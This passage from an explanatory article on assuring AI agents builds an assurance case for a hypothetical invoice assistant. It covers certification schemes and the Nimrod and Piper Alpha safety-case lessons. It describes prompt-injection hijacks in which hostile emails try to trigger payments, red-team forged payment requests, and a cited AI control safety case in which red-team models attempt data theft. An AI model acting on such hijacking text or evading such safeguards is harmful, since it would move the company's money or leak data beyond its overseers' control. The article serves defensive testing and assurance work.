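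The story also cites two former officials who say that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an earlier report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. For now, the lack of publications matters more to buyers. CAISI's study of agent hijacking was one of the few detailed tests that didn't come from a vendor or a security company, and buyers can't count on more.

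### Certificates that companies can buy

Private certification has developed faster. The scheme most clearly designed for agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents. According to Adversa AI, it has more than 50 controls, covering security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. It requires quarterly adversarial tests, and the firm Schellman carries out the audits.

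Vendors of agents often hold more general certificates as well:

| Certificate | What it covers | What it leaves open for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A vendor's controls for an agent, with quarterly attack tests | Whether the accounts department has connected and configured the product safely |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI systems | Whether any particular agent resists attack |
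| SOC 2 Type II | Security and privacy controls in operation over 6 to 12 months | Whether a hostile email can start a payment |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US federal agencies | Which of the company's own data and tools the agent can reach |

Quarterly testing is better than a single test at launch, but a reader can't tell from the certificate's name how hard the testers tried. A fault that appears just after one test could also go unnoticed for three months.

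Adversa AI leaves certificates out of its formula, except as supporting evidence, because it considers them mostly about how a company is run. A vendor can have excellent procedures and still ship an agent without a sandbox. The objection is fair, but it applies less to AIUC-1, whose testing includes attacks on the product.

Mallah warns that agents can cause harm when they interact even if each one complies with a standard, so certifying each agent isn't enough to certify the whole system. He also notes that many agents may share one model and fail together. If an insurer covered a thousand certified invoice assistants built on the same model, a single new attack could produce a thousand claims in one week.

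### An assurance case for the invoice assistant

An assurance case is a written argument that a system meets a stated claim. It gives the evidence and assumptions for each step, whereas a certificate records that the system passed. Engineers have long used assurance cases for safety in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries. In Britain, operators of offshore oil platforms have had to write them since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

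An assurance case breaks its main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A good case also lists defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or show that the evidence doesn't support it.

The invoice assistant's main claim could be that "for the next six months, nobody outside the company can use the assistant to send money to an unregistered account, or more than £50,000 a week to registered ones." This assumes that the bank's own systems work and that no employee is helping the attacker. The first three rows below support the claim, and the fourth concerns the smaller losses that it doesn't cover.

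| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Changes that void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every payment the assistant can cause goes through the payment check | The bank's list of payments matches the check's log for three months; an audit found no other route | A bank password on the drive, or a payment that is missing from the log | A new tool, credential or bank connection |
| 2. The check refuses unregistered accounts and enforces the weekly cap | A review of the code; forged requests sent straight to the harness, some with one digit changed | One forged payment that goes through | Any change to the check or the harness |
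| 3. Only an employee can change the register, after phoning the supplier | A list of who can write to it; a failed attempt to change it through the assistant's notes | A program that can still write to it, or an employee who skips the call | New write access to the register, or a new procedure |
| 4. Hijacks by strangers cost less than £500 a year in wasted time | The model's benchmark score, plus adaptive attacks on the department's own setup | A new attack that works often | A new model, prompt or source of incoming text |

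The benchmark score appears only in the fourth row, where the evidence needed is practical to collect. Suppose, as before, that the assistant receives 50 hostile messages a year, and that each hijack now costs about £100 of the clerk's time. The department can tolerate five hijacks a year, which is an attack success rate of 10%. By the 3/n rule, about 30 trials without a successful attack support that figure for attacks of the kind tested. When the model alone protected the payments, 240,000 trials were needed.

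If the benchmark is badly wrong and 30% of hostile messages succeed, the department faces 15 hijacks and £1,500 in wasted time. It would want to fix that, but the main claim would still hold because it doesn't rely on the model to resist attacks.

The last column also makes updates easier to handle. A new model version reopens only row 4, unless the update also adds tools. Connecting the assistant to a shared calendar would reopen row 1, and also row 4 if outsiders can write to the calendar. To notice such changes, the department needs a current list of components. Mallah proposes that vendors supply one for every agent, covering the model, the harness, the tools and third-party parts, with their versions and known weaknesses.

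Researchers have begun to write similar arguments for more ambitious agents. Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* that a hypothetical agent inside an AI company won't steal sensitive data. In their sketch, a red team builds models that try to steal data and tests whether the safeguards catch them. The forged payment requests in row 2 test safeguards in the same way.

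### How assurance cases fail

In September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for it not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that writing the case had become a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe, and they missed the dangers that led to the crash.

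Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this danger is inherent in the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends looking for ways the system could be unsafe. The column of defeaters is a partial remedy, but whoever writes the case can fill it with defeaters that are easy to dismiss. It would be better for someone else to write that column and be judged by what they find.

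Assurance cases can also take a lot of work to write and maintain. The invoice assistant's case fits in a small table because its claim is narrow and the threat model and the audit already provide most of the evidence. A general-purpose coding agent has far more tools and no short list of forbidden outcomes, so its case would be long and need constant revision. A vendor could share the work by writing the parts common to all customers, such as the tests of its harness. Each customer would still have to write the parts about its own credentials and data.

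An assurance case also depends on its reviewers, since no formula determines whether the evidence is sufficient. Putting numbers on the steps helps a little. If the department is 95% sure of each of the first three rows, it can be at least 85% sure that all three are true, because the three 5% chances of error add up to at most 15%. But the 95% is somebody's judgment, and it doesn't account for routes the case omits. A weak step can be easy to miss in a fluent document, and a language model can now write one in minutes. The reviewer therefore needs access to the deployment and permission to send the harness a forged payment and observe the result.
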